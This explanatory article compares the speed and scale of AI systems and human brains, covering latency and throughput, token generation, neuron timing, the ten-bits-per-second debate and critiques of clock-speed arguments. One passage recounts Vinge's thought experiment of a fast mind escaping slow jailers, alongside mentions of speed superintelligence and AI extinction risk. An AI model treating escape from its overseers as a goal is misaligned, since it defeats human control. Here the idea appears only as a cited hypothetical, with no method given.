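# Relative speed and scale of artificial and biological cognition

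## Serial speed, parallel scale and the units that measure them

Artificial and biological cognition can be compared by serial speed and parallel scale. Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another. Parallel scale is how much work a system, or a population of systems, does at the same time. A brain has an enormous number of slow parts, while a computer chip has very fast parts, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of one AI system at once. Comparisons often end in a single large multiple, such as the claim that AI "thinks thousands of times faster" than people. Readers can't interpret such a figure without knowing which quantity it measures and in what unit.

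Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond the human level. They observe that extra computing power can speed up a digital system's internal processing through faster sequential computation, which they call depth, or more parallel computation, which they call breadth. Either can help with some tasks, but only depth helps with others.

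### Latency and throughput

Suppose a town lies 60 miles from a city and traffic moves at 60 miles per hour. On a clear road, a driver with a car twice as fast arrives in half an hour instead of an hour. If the highway authority doubles the number of lanes instead, twice as many cars can reach the city every hour, but each trip still takes an hour. The time for one trip is the latency, and the number of cars that arrive per hour is the throughput. In computing, latency is the time from the start of an operation to its result, and throughput is the total work completed per unit of time across all jobs.

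When a system runs steadily, its throughput equals the number of jobs in progress divided by the latency of each. A service that handles 100 requests at once and takes 10 seconds over each completes 10 requests per second, as does one that handles 10 at once and takes one second over each. But a customer of the first service waits ten times as long. These delays add up when each job needs the result of the one before. A task of 1,000 such steps can have only one request in progress at a time, so it takes nearly three hours on the first service and about 17 minutes on the second.

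### The brain

Neurons, the brain's signaling cells, receive signals from one another across junctions called synapses. When a neuron's voltage crosses a threshold, it sends out its own signal, called a spike. *Precise Spiking Motifs in Neurobiological and Neuromorphic Data* (Grimaldi, Gruel and colleagues, 2022) describes spikes as all-or-none pulses that last about one millisecond.

The usual count of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that number to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second team's data from five female brains, obtained with the same method, imply an average of 61 to 73 billion, and the gap remains unexplained. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons with machines, because the number of synapses is much less certain. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More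 than MACs*, a review of brains and AI hardware, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, or about 6,000 per neuron, and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second. The average neuron therefore fires once every 1.4 seconds, which is very slow by the standards of electronics. But 86 billion neurons at that rate produce about 60 billion spikes per second, and if each spike reaches 6,000 synapses, the total is about 360 trillion synaptic events per second.

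No central clock seems to synchronize all this activity. An ordinary processor has a clock signal, which must run slowly enough for the slowest circuit on the chip. Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, argues that the visual brain has no such clock. His evidence comes from experiments in which people watched stimuli that rapidly changed both color and direction of motion, and matched each direction with the color that had been on the screen about 80 milliseconds earlier. This mismatch should not occur if a central mechanism waited for the color and motion systems to finish before combining their results. Zeki's case rests on vision, and extending it to the rest of the brain is conjecture, though Grimaldi and colleagues also describe spikes as events that need no centralized clock.

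### A language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also networks of simple units, but the network exists only as software. Its connections are numbers called weights or parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion. The units are arranged in layers, which a chip computes in a fixed order. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

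Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, an MIT doctoral thesis, sets out the consequence. The model treats the probability of a text of n tokens as a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token after the first depends on every token before it, so a forward pass cannot begin until the previous pass has produced its token. Writing n tokens therefore takes n serial steps. Adding chips can shorten each step but cannot reduce the number of steps.

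A model can read its prompt in parallel because the whole prompt exists before the model starts. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes how the first pass takes all the prompt's tokens through the layers in parallel, while each later pass yields one new token per request. A model can therefore read a long document far faster than it can write one, so a claim about its speed should specify reading or writing.

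Engineers have found ways to make text generation less sequential. In speculative decoding, a smaller model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those before the first failure. The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions per pass, though their quality tends to be lower than that of one-at-a-time generation unless they use many passes. Jin's approach trains models to mark the parts of an answer that do not depend on each other. When asked for the distance between two points, such a model can extract the coordinates and recall the distance formula simultaneously, but it must do both before it can calculate. The method made answers 1.21 to 1.93 times faster on average, a gain that leaves most of the sequential steps in place, and changes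 in quality ranged from 2.2% better to 7.1% worse.

### One model, many instances

Developers build a model by training it. A computer predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. It ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged, so any number of machines can use copies of the same file at the same time.

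Each running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task, is an instance. An instance that acts through tools over many steps, such as by searching the web or running code, is an agent. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy an AI system without loss, including its memory state, and can start, halt and resume instances as needed. Nothing comparable is possible with a person. As Olin-Ammentorp notes, the brain has no separate training and inference phases, so learning immediately changes the only brain a person has. "The model" and "the instance" are easy to confuse because people have no equivalent distinction.

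Instances can share a chip. In every forward pass the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which takes as long for one request as for thirty. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, moves up to 3.3 terabytes per second, so fetching 10 gigabytes of weights takes about three milliseconds per pass. Operators make better use of each fetch by serving many requests in the same pass, and the number of requests is the batch size. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy used per token as (mb + k)/b, where b is the batch size. This equals m + k/b, so one can read k as the fixed energy needed to load the weights, which is shared among more users as the batch grows, and m as the energy that each further request adds. But larger batches require more computation and data movement per pass, so each user waits longer between tokens. On a given set of chips, an operator can therefore run more instances in parallel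 by accepting a lower speed for each, up to a point.

### FLOP and tokens

The standard measure of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. The EU AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assigning a value.

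FLOP is a quantity of work, and FLOP/s is a rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, works through an example in its guide *Estimation*. The image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak rate of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips achieved 30% of their peak, which gives a total training compute of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total would be the same for 2,500 chips running for one day or 100 chips running for 25 days, so a FLOP count alone doesn't show how long a computation took.

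Two rules of thumb connect FLOP to tokens. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and uses twice as much compute as the forward pass, so a single run through the data takes about 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while processing one token at inference takes 2 × 10¹¹. The same compute used for training could process 30 trillion tokens at inference, three times the length of the training text. This is the main reason a developer with enough hardware to train a model can also run a great many instances of it. In practice, the hardware processes fewer tokens than this calculation suggests. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) explains that a chip generating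 text in small batches tends to spend its time moving data from memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Brains have no natural FLOP count. To compare energy use, Olin-Ammentorp treats one synaptic event as equivalent to one multiplication, but concedes that this is reductive because a synapse releases its chemicals probabilistically and its timing matters.

Tokens are easier to translate into human terms. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters or three-quarters of a word. At that ratio, a 300-word page is about 400 tokens, and a model that writes 100 tokens per second writes about 75 words per second. The ratio varies with the model and the language, and authors use different ones. Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word,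 which would make the same 100 tokens only 50 words. Many models also generate reasoning tokens before they reply, which OpenAI counts as output even though users do not see them as part of the answer. A one-sentence answer may therefore require thousands of serial steps.

### Three questions that people run together

Writing about AI often merges how fast one system thinks, how many systems can run, and how fast a group of them changes. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, does this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" partly as millions of instances that can work separately or together, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit them. He later imagines a country of 50 million such minds, in which the systems run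 "hundreds of times faster than humans" but the country takes ten cognitive actions for every human one. The tenfold figure may already allow for outside delays, but it is unclear whether it describes a single instance or the whole country.

The speed of one instance does not determine how many instances can run at once, which depends on the number of chips, their memory and the batch size. An operator who cuts the batch size to get faster answers will usually serve fewer people with the same equipment. Running more instances does not speed up every task either. A million instances that each work at a human pace could translate a million letters in the time one person needs for one letter. But if the task is a proof in which each of 200 lemmas builds on the last, they may finish little sooner than a single instance would. They can waste less time on dead ends by trying several approaches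 at once, but they still have to prove the lemmas in order.

How fast a group changes also depends on how often its members exchange messages, how many rounds they need and what they have to wait for. Agents that compose a reply in five seconds but check a shared message board once an hour will not use the board to settle on a new convention within minutes. Adding members may even slow the group down. Genewein and colleagues expect larger groups to need more orchestration, possibly with quickly diminishing returns, and they leave open how far the gains depend on whether a problem splits into parallel parts. But a group of instances can change very quickly without any member thinking faster. If an operator replaces the weights or standing instructions that a million instances share, all of them can behave differently from the next request onward, whereas a human profession of that size has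 to teach its members separately.

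## How fast the brain works, from nerve signals to behaviour

The brain works at several speeds, and a comparison with a machine can give very different results depending on which speed it uses. A spike lasts about a millisecond, a person takes a few tenths of a second to see something and respond to it, and an expert typist copying a manuscript makes about ten keystrokes per second.

### Spikes, synapses and nerve fibers

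A neuron needs a short recovery period after each spike, which limits most cells to several hundred spikes per second, a rate they reach only in brief bursts. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 review by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, puts the typical average in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few spikes per second. The cells that carry signals out of the eye can average 50 spikes per second under strong stimulation.

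A neuron that fires rarely can still respond quickly. Zheng and Meister cite recordings in which a single fiber of the optic nerve signaled the arrival of a visual feature to within one millisecond. They also estimate that each spike carries about 2 bits of information, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A cortical neuron that fires a few times per second can therefore transmit roughly 10 bits per second.

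Passing a signal to the next neuron takes longer than the spike. At a chemical synapse, the spike causes the first cell to release molecules that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the second cell. This takes about 0.5 to 1 millisecond at a fast synapse. The second cell then adds up its inputs until its voltage crosses the threshold for firing, which usually takes several more milliseconds.

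Distance adds further delay. Thin nerve fibers without myelin, a fatty insulating sheath, conduct spikes at roughly 0.5 to 2 meters per second, while the thickest insulated fibers reach about 100 meters per second. Over the meter or so between the lower spine and the foot, a signal takes about ten milliseconds in a fast fiber and up to two seconds in a slow one. Within the head, a signal that travels 10 centimeters at 10 meters per second also takes ten milliseconds, so travel along a fiber can take longer than crossing the synapse at its end.

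Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain implants, notes that mammalian brain volume grew several thousandfold over evolution while the brain's main electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. A small population of thick, fast fibers may compensate for the delays that longer distances would cause. Jiang also reports a more speculative proposal from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscles set the pace. The proteins that contract muscle differ little among mammals, so a large animal's brain has to deliver its commands within about the same time as a small one's.

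### Recognition and reaction times

The brain needs up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, according to *Artificial Stupidity*, a review of human cognitive limits. During reading, the eyes typically rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds before jumping to the next.

Choosing a response takes additional time, which depends on the number of options. In a 1952 experiment, William Hick seated people before two to ten lamps that lit up in random order and had them press the key that matched each lamp. Their reaction times ran to hundreds of milliseconds and grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measuring the choices in bits, and found that reaction time rose linearly with the number of bits. Zheng and Meister give the slope as 5 bits per second, which means that each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds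 one bit and about 200 milliseconds.

When a person faces two such tasks at once, the second response is delayed if its signal arrives while the person is still preparing the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It appears even when both tasks are very simple, and it is some of the best evidence that deliberate action has a serial stage, which handles one task at a time.

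### The 100-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used these timings to draw a conclusion about how the brain must compute. Their paper *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* starts from two observations. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything useful, and people carry out complex behaviors, such as recognizing an object and naming it, in a few hundred milliseconds. If the whole task takes 500 milliseconds and each step takes 5, then

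500 ms ÷ 5 ms per step = 100 steps

The brain has to perform such a task in about a hundred sequential steps. A conventional computer program for the same task might execute millions of instructions in sequence, so it cannot literally describe what neurons do. The brain must do a lot of work in each step by using huge numbers of neurons at the same time.

The figure of 100 steps is a rough estimate. The eye, nerves and muscles take up part of the half second. The eye itself responds slowly, and Zheng and Meister note that the signal from a cone, a receptor cell used in daylight, can change only about 20 times per second. If 300 milliseconds remain for the brain and each step takes 10 milliseconds, there is time for only 30 steps. On the other hand, a single neuron may perform more than one simple operation while it combines its inputs. Neither correction brings the figure close to millions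 of serial steps.

Artificial networks later showed that a few sequential steps can be enough for a hard perceptual task. AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using 650,000 artificial neurons in only eight main layers. The layers run in sequence, but all the units within a layer can run at the same time.

The argument covers only what a person can do in a fraction of a second. Someone who thinks about a chess position for ten minutes has time for a very long chain of steps, and seems to need it. Zheng and Meister cite research finding that even grandmasters examine candidate moves one at a time, although following them all at once would be a great advantage. Players recognize a position mostly through parallel processing but search through its consequences largely in sequence.

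### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure the speed of this serial stage across many kinds of behavior. They treat a person as a communication channel that takes in information and produces actions, and they ask how many bits per second pass through it. The method needs a definite task, because the task determines which differences between actions matter. If a typist presses a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91, the text stays the same, so the difference counts as noise. If the typist presses a different key, the text changes. The information in the behavior is

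I = H(A) − H(A | C)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, which measures in bits how varied and unpredictable they are. H(A | C) is the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the whole context C, including the task and everything the person has done so far. When a person makes no errors, H(A | C) is zero and all the variation in their actions serves the task.

An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or two per second. At five characters per word, that is ten keystrokes per second. Counting the 26 letters as equally likely would give 4.7 bits per keystroke and a total of 47 bits per second, but English is highly predictable, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. The result is

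2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists exploit this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type far more slowly than the expert in the example. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words per minute among 168,000 volunteers, which is about 4 bits per second by the same method.

Finger movement might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so Cherry took in about 65 bits during inspection, or 11.8 bits per second.

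That rate could still reflect the difficulty of holding the cube in short-term memory for a few seconds. Memory competitions help test this because contestants must retain the material for much longer. One record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and correctly recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a shuffled deck of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds and began recalling it five minutes after first seeing the deck. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second. The longer delay evidently did not reduce the rate far below the cuber's.

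Zheng and Meister compiled these and other estimates, which range from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Rapid arm movements between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
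| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing drawn objects | 30–50 |

The tenfold spread partly reflects different ways of counting. The speech figure is based on sounds and includes much of the redundancy that the typing calculation removes. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a separate estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words. The figure for objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is a choice among about 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. Assuming a different vocabulary size would change the result.

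Some of the individual entries are also questionable. For Tetris, the review assumes that a player chooses among 36 equally likely placements, worth about 5.2 bits, and places three to four pieces per second. That gives between 16 and 21 bits per second, more than twice the 7 in the table. For StarCraft, the review's text gives 16.7 bits per second for a champion at the height of battle, but its table gives 10. These discrepancies don't change the order of magnitude, but they are a reason to treat the review's overall estimate of 10 bits per second as a round number.

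Estimates of the capacity of the brain's serial stage range from a few bits to about a hundred bits per second, with most of the measured tasks in the lower part of that range. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with an ordinary mouse achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts cognitive control, the coordination of thought and action toward a goal, at 3 to 4 bits per second. *Vision* (2025), a paper on how people see, uses a bottleneck of about 100 bits per second.

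### The gap between the senses and behavior

The senses take in information much faster than people act on it. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cone has about 100 distinguishable voltage levels and a bandwidth of 20 Hz, which gives it a capacity of about 270 bits per second. One eye has about 6 million cones, which together can carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this to 10⁹ and dividing by the 10 bits per second of human behaviour gives a ratio of 10⁸, so the brain uses about one bit in every hundred million for the task at hand. Zheng and Meister discuss the ratio in The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*.

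The ratio depends on where one measures the input. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and at 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike its capacity is 10⁸ bits per second, a tenth of what the cones can supply. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10⁷ bits per second, based on guinea pig recordings scaled up to the human retina. Using that estimate instead of the cones' capacity reduces the ratio from a hundred million to a million.

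The ratio also compares a typing rate that excludes everything predictable about English with a maximum capacity for the cones. Real scenes are predictable too, since neighboring points usually have similar colors and brightness, so the cones ordinarily deliver much less information than this maximum. Correcting for this would still leave an enormous gap, but the exact factor of 10⁸ has little meaning.

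Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The retina sends out a million signals at once, and the first visual area of the cortex analyzes them in about 10,000 modules, each with roughly 100,000 neurons. Later stages appear to handle one task at a time. At a crowded party, for example, a listener hears many conversations but can follow only one.

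Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for this restriction. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause, because a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings about simple perceptual decisions, and a fruit fly manages flight, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000. One proposal is that brains first evolved to steer a body, which can be in only one place and make one movement at a time. Zheng and Meister also suggest that the extra neurons may let people switch quickly among small tasks. Making a cup of tea involves about 45 such tasks, and each needs different information from the senses.

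### The dispute over the ten-bit figure

Several objections rest on the feeling that the mind takes in much more than 10 bits per second. People said to have photographic memories should win every memory contest, but the actual champions work at the rates given above. The strongest contrary evidence is a 1970 report of one person who seemed to memorize images of 10,000 random dots after studying each for two minutes. That would require close to 100 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister know of no supporting reports. They explain the impression of a richly detailed visual scene as an illusion that arises because people can look at any point whenever they want, even though they see fine detail only near the center of their gaze.

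The senses could also be changing the brain without a person's awareness. Zheng and Meister answer this with experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Even if a kitten's visual system adapted perfectly to a world in which edges spanned 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This well-studied kind of unconscious learning therefore needs little information, though Zheng and Meister leave open the possibility that other kinds need more.

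A more serious objection concerns movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would produce a vastly higher rate. He still called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a formal rebuttal in *Nature Neuroscience*. *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* argues, according to Xie and Alanwar's summary, that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

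Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, offers a number for posture. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times per second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This calculation repeats the mistake of counting the keys on a keyboard, because it treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely. When a person walks, the joints move together in a regular cycle, so the real figure for these 14 groups at this resolution must be lower. However, the human body also has many more joints and can control them much more finely. The number is therefore a better indication of the size of the problem than of what the nervous system does.

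The arm-movement experiments in the table cannot settle the question, because they score only whether the hand reached its target and leave out the constant adjustments that kept the person upright. Jiang argues that the measure's purpose justifies this exclusion. A person turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, while trained motor routines, reflexes and the cube's own mechanism handle the grip and finger movements. On this view, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people update their high-level choices.

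Both sides accept a low rate for deliberate thought, so they disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ on whether to call that rate the throughput of the whole human being. Xie and Alanwar restrict the figure to language, reading and deliberate choice, the functions that a language model imitates. This makes sense for comparisons with chatbots, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how a person compares with a machine that has to control a body.

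Jiang also raises the possibility that people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the fingers or the voice. Existing measurements can't exclude this because they all rely on behavior produced through a natural body. The memory and cubing results make it less likely, since taking in information appears to be about as slow as acting on it, but they don't measure what a person does with information already in the head.

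### Speaking, reading and inner speech

Words per minute is a cruder measure than bits per second, but it can be compared directly with a language model's output. Zheng and Meister use 160 words per minute for speech, the pace recommended for narrating a presentation so that listeners can follow comfortably. This is only a third faster than the expert typist. People who talk faster tend to use words that are more common and less informative.

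Silent reading is faster, averaging 238 words per minute for adults reading nonfiction in English, according to Xie and Alanwar. At five characters per word and one bit per character, this is about 20 bits per second, well below the 28 to 45 in the table. The table's range is the number of letters the eye can take in at each stop multiplied by the number of stops per second. It corresponds to 336 to 540 words per minute, which is faster than most people read. Skimmers can reach about 700 words per minute, but they understand less of the text.

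Forecasters of AI labor need an estimate of the speed of human thought in words per minute to convert a model's output into human working time. Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?* uses about 380 words per minute, which is 2.4 times the pace of narration and 1.6 times the average reading speed. This is plausible for a person thinking in words without having to pronounce them. But it is much less firm than the figures for speech and reading, because estimates of inner speech depend on what people report about their own thoughts, while an observer can count words said aloud.

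Estimates of how fast people think in words also depend on what the researcher counts. Inner speech is often abbreviated, and a single word such as "keys" may stand for "I should check whether I left my keys in the car." Rodney Korba's 1990 study *The Rate of Inner Speech* asked people to solve short problems silently, report the fragments they had thought, and then expand them into full sentences. Counting the expanded sentences gave a rate above 4,000 words per minute, more than ten times the figure that Steinhardt uses. This rate counts the words people would need to explain their thoughts to someone else, and nobody actually runs through 4,000 words in a minute. A claim about how many times faster a machine thinks than a person can therefore change by a factor of ten depending on how the length of a thought is defined.

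Some thinking may involve no words, and a rate in words per minute has no clear meaning for it. In studies reviewed by Xie and Alanwar, adults who report little inner speech do worse than others on verbal memory and judging rhymes, but equally well on other tasks. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people believe.

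## Does chip clock speed show that AI thinks faster?

One popular argument infers the speed of machine thought from the speed of electronic parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. A page of the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, restates the figures. Transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can turn on and off billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, it could still do that work 10,000 times faster than the neuron:

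10⁹ operations/s ÷ (1,000 operations/spike × 100 spikes/s) = 10,000

The next step in the argument is to take this ratio as the speedup for a whole train of thought. That works only if a thought takes about as many spike-like steps in the machine as in the brain, and if results can travel between the machine's parts without long delays.

### From fast components to fast minds

The comparison is much older than modern AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, used it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) to estimate the cost of an intelligent machine. Good started from 10 billion neurons in the cortex, then added that the resulting cost might be too high, because one future electronic component, working about a million times as fast as a neuron, could do the work of many neurons.

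Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good again expected a million-fold advantage in speed. But he thought a machine smarter than any person would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", because the cortex has billions of neurons (he now put the number at five billion), each with thousands of synapses. Even if one component could do the work of a million neurons, replacing all five billion would take 5,000 components working at once, and many more if each synapse needed separate work. Such a machine would also think no faster than a person, since each component would use up its speed advantage by imitating a million neurons in turn. Good admitted that the brain might do more operations than a machine with reliable parts would need, in which case less parallelism might be enough.

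In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) considered a mind that uses the whole advantage to think faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the jailers, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the most important kind, because a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight.

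In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "speed superintelligence", meaning a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it sink toward the carpet for several hours. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, which would feel like a little over an hour.) At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day would hold about 900 years of uninterrupted thought. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, such a mind might cope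 with the slowness of the outside world by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

The thought experiment assumes these speedups. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom compares a neuron's peak rate of 200 spikes per second with a 2 GHz processor's two billion clock cycles per second, a ratio of ten million. But that ratio doesn't account for how many cycles the emulation would need for each moment of thought.

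### The figures in the argument

The figure for transistors is sound. A chip's clock runs more slowly than its transistors can switch, because a signal has to pass through a chain of them in each cycle. However, the speed advantage has almost stopped growing. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a question on a web forum, lists some milestones: Intel introduced a 3 GHz processor in 2002, IBM's fastest production chip ran at 5.5 GHz ten years later, and enthusiasts got an AMD chip to 8.79 GHz in 2012 by cooling it with liquid nitrogen. Chipmakers have since made most of their gains by having chips do more work per cycle and in parallel.

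A hundred spikes per second is far above the average firing rate in the cortex, but that average is a poor measure of how quickly neurons compute. A better measure is the 5 to 10 milliseconds a neuron needs to take in its inputs and pass on a result. This allows 100 to 200 sequential steps per second, so the argument's figure is about right, though for a different reason. Using the one-millisecond duration of a spike instead would give 1,000 steps per second and reduce the advantage from 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold.

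When readers argued online in 2025 about the book's passage, the figure they disputed most was the 1,000 transistor operations. Some critics took it to mean the total amount of switching. A neuron has at least a thousand synapses, and each needs at least one arithmetic operation per spike. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each. By this count, a single spike involves about 20 million transistors, and one critic would not rule out billions of transistor operations.

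Defenders replied that 1,000 refers to operations in sequence, each of which can involve any number of transistors. The supplement supports this reading, since it describes hundreds of transistors that change state 1,000 times in series for every spike. Counting only sequential operations gives a much smaller number than counting all of them. Suppose a simple model neuron multiplies 6,000 inputs by their weights and adds up the results. With enough circuits, all the multiplications can happen at once, and adding the products in pairs takes 13 rounds. If each operation takes about eight clock cycles, the one round of multiplication and 13 rounds of addition take about 112 cycles, well below 1,000.

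One critic had already dropped an objection to the passage, persuaded by a different argument about clock speed and power use. Another critic, who disagreed with that change of mind, accepted the explanation about operations in sequence but pointed out that a machine performing so many operations at once needs far more than one transistor per neuron. A large AI chip has roughly as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but that doesn't make the two evenly matched.

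Real neurons are more complicated than the model, and nobody knows how many sequential operations it would take to reproduce the useful part of what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a network whose neurons are simply on or off would probably not do the work of a brain, and that one with hard-wired rules could not learn. Their 1,000 operations cover the information carried by a spike but not the process that determines whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that process required a sequence much longer than 1,000 operations, but they cite no measurement. The factor of 10,000 is therefore an illustration and could be far too high or far too low.

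### From clock cycles to tokens

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, objected to using clock speed to measure how fast AI thinks in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). A clock cycle on an AI chip lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short for the chip to do anything useful for a language model. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, takes about 30 cycles to fetch a number from the nearest cache (a small store of fast memory) and 200 to 350 cycles to fetch one from the next cache.

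A language model's basic operation is matrix multiplication, which combines a layer's inputs with a large table of weights. Any matrix multiplication takes an A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic circuits takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and each has to wait for the one before:

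200 multiplications × 100 µs = 20 ms per forward pass

The model can therefore write at most 50 tokens per second for any one user, although the chip can serve many users in the same pass. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so the model writes more than 2,200 words per minute, over nine times the average reading speed. Erdil called this "not too far from human reading speed", which understates the difference, but it is still far smaller than the factor of millions that comparing clock speed with firing rate would suggest.

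Erdil also estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about as much as an H100. A forward pass of a leading model took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP, so the brain would have enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded from this that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This argument is weaker than the one from timing, because a chip's FLOP/s rating describes arithmetic that a user can run on it, whereas the brain's figure is a guess at what simulating its internal activity would require, and no person can use that capacity to write 1,000 tokens per second.

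The 20-millisecond figure is for chips and models of early 2024, run in a way that keeps the hardware busy. An operator who cares more about speed can divide each multiplication among many chips. Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022) calculates that if 512 to 2,048 A100s share the work, each multiplication takes 4 to 5 microseconds. A model with 160 multiplications in sequence then completes a pass in about 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens per second. Steinhardt calculated that an operator willing to leave chips half idle could go another four times faster before communication delays became the limit.

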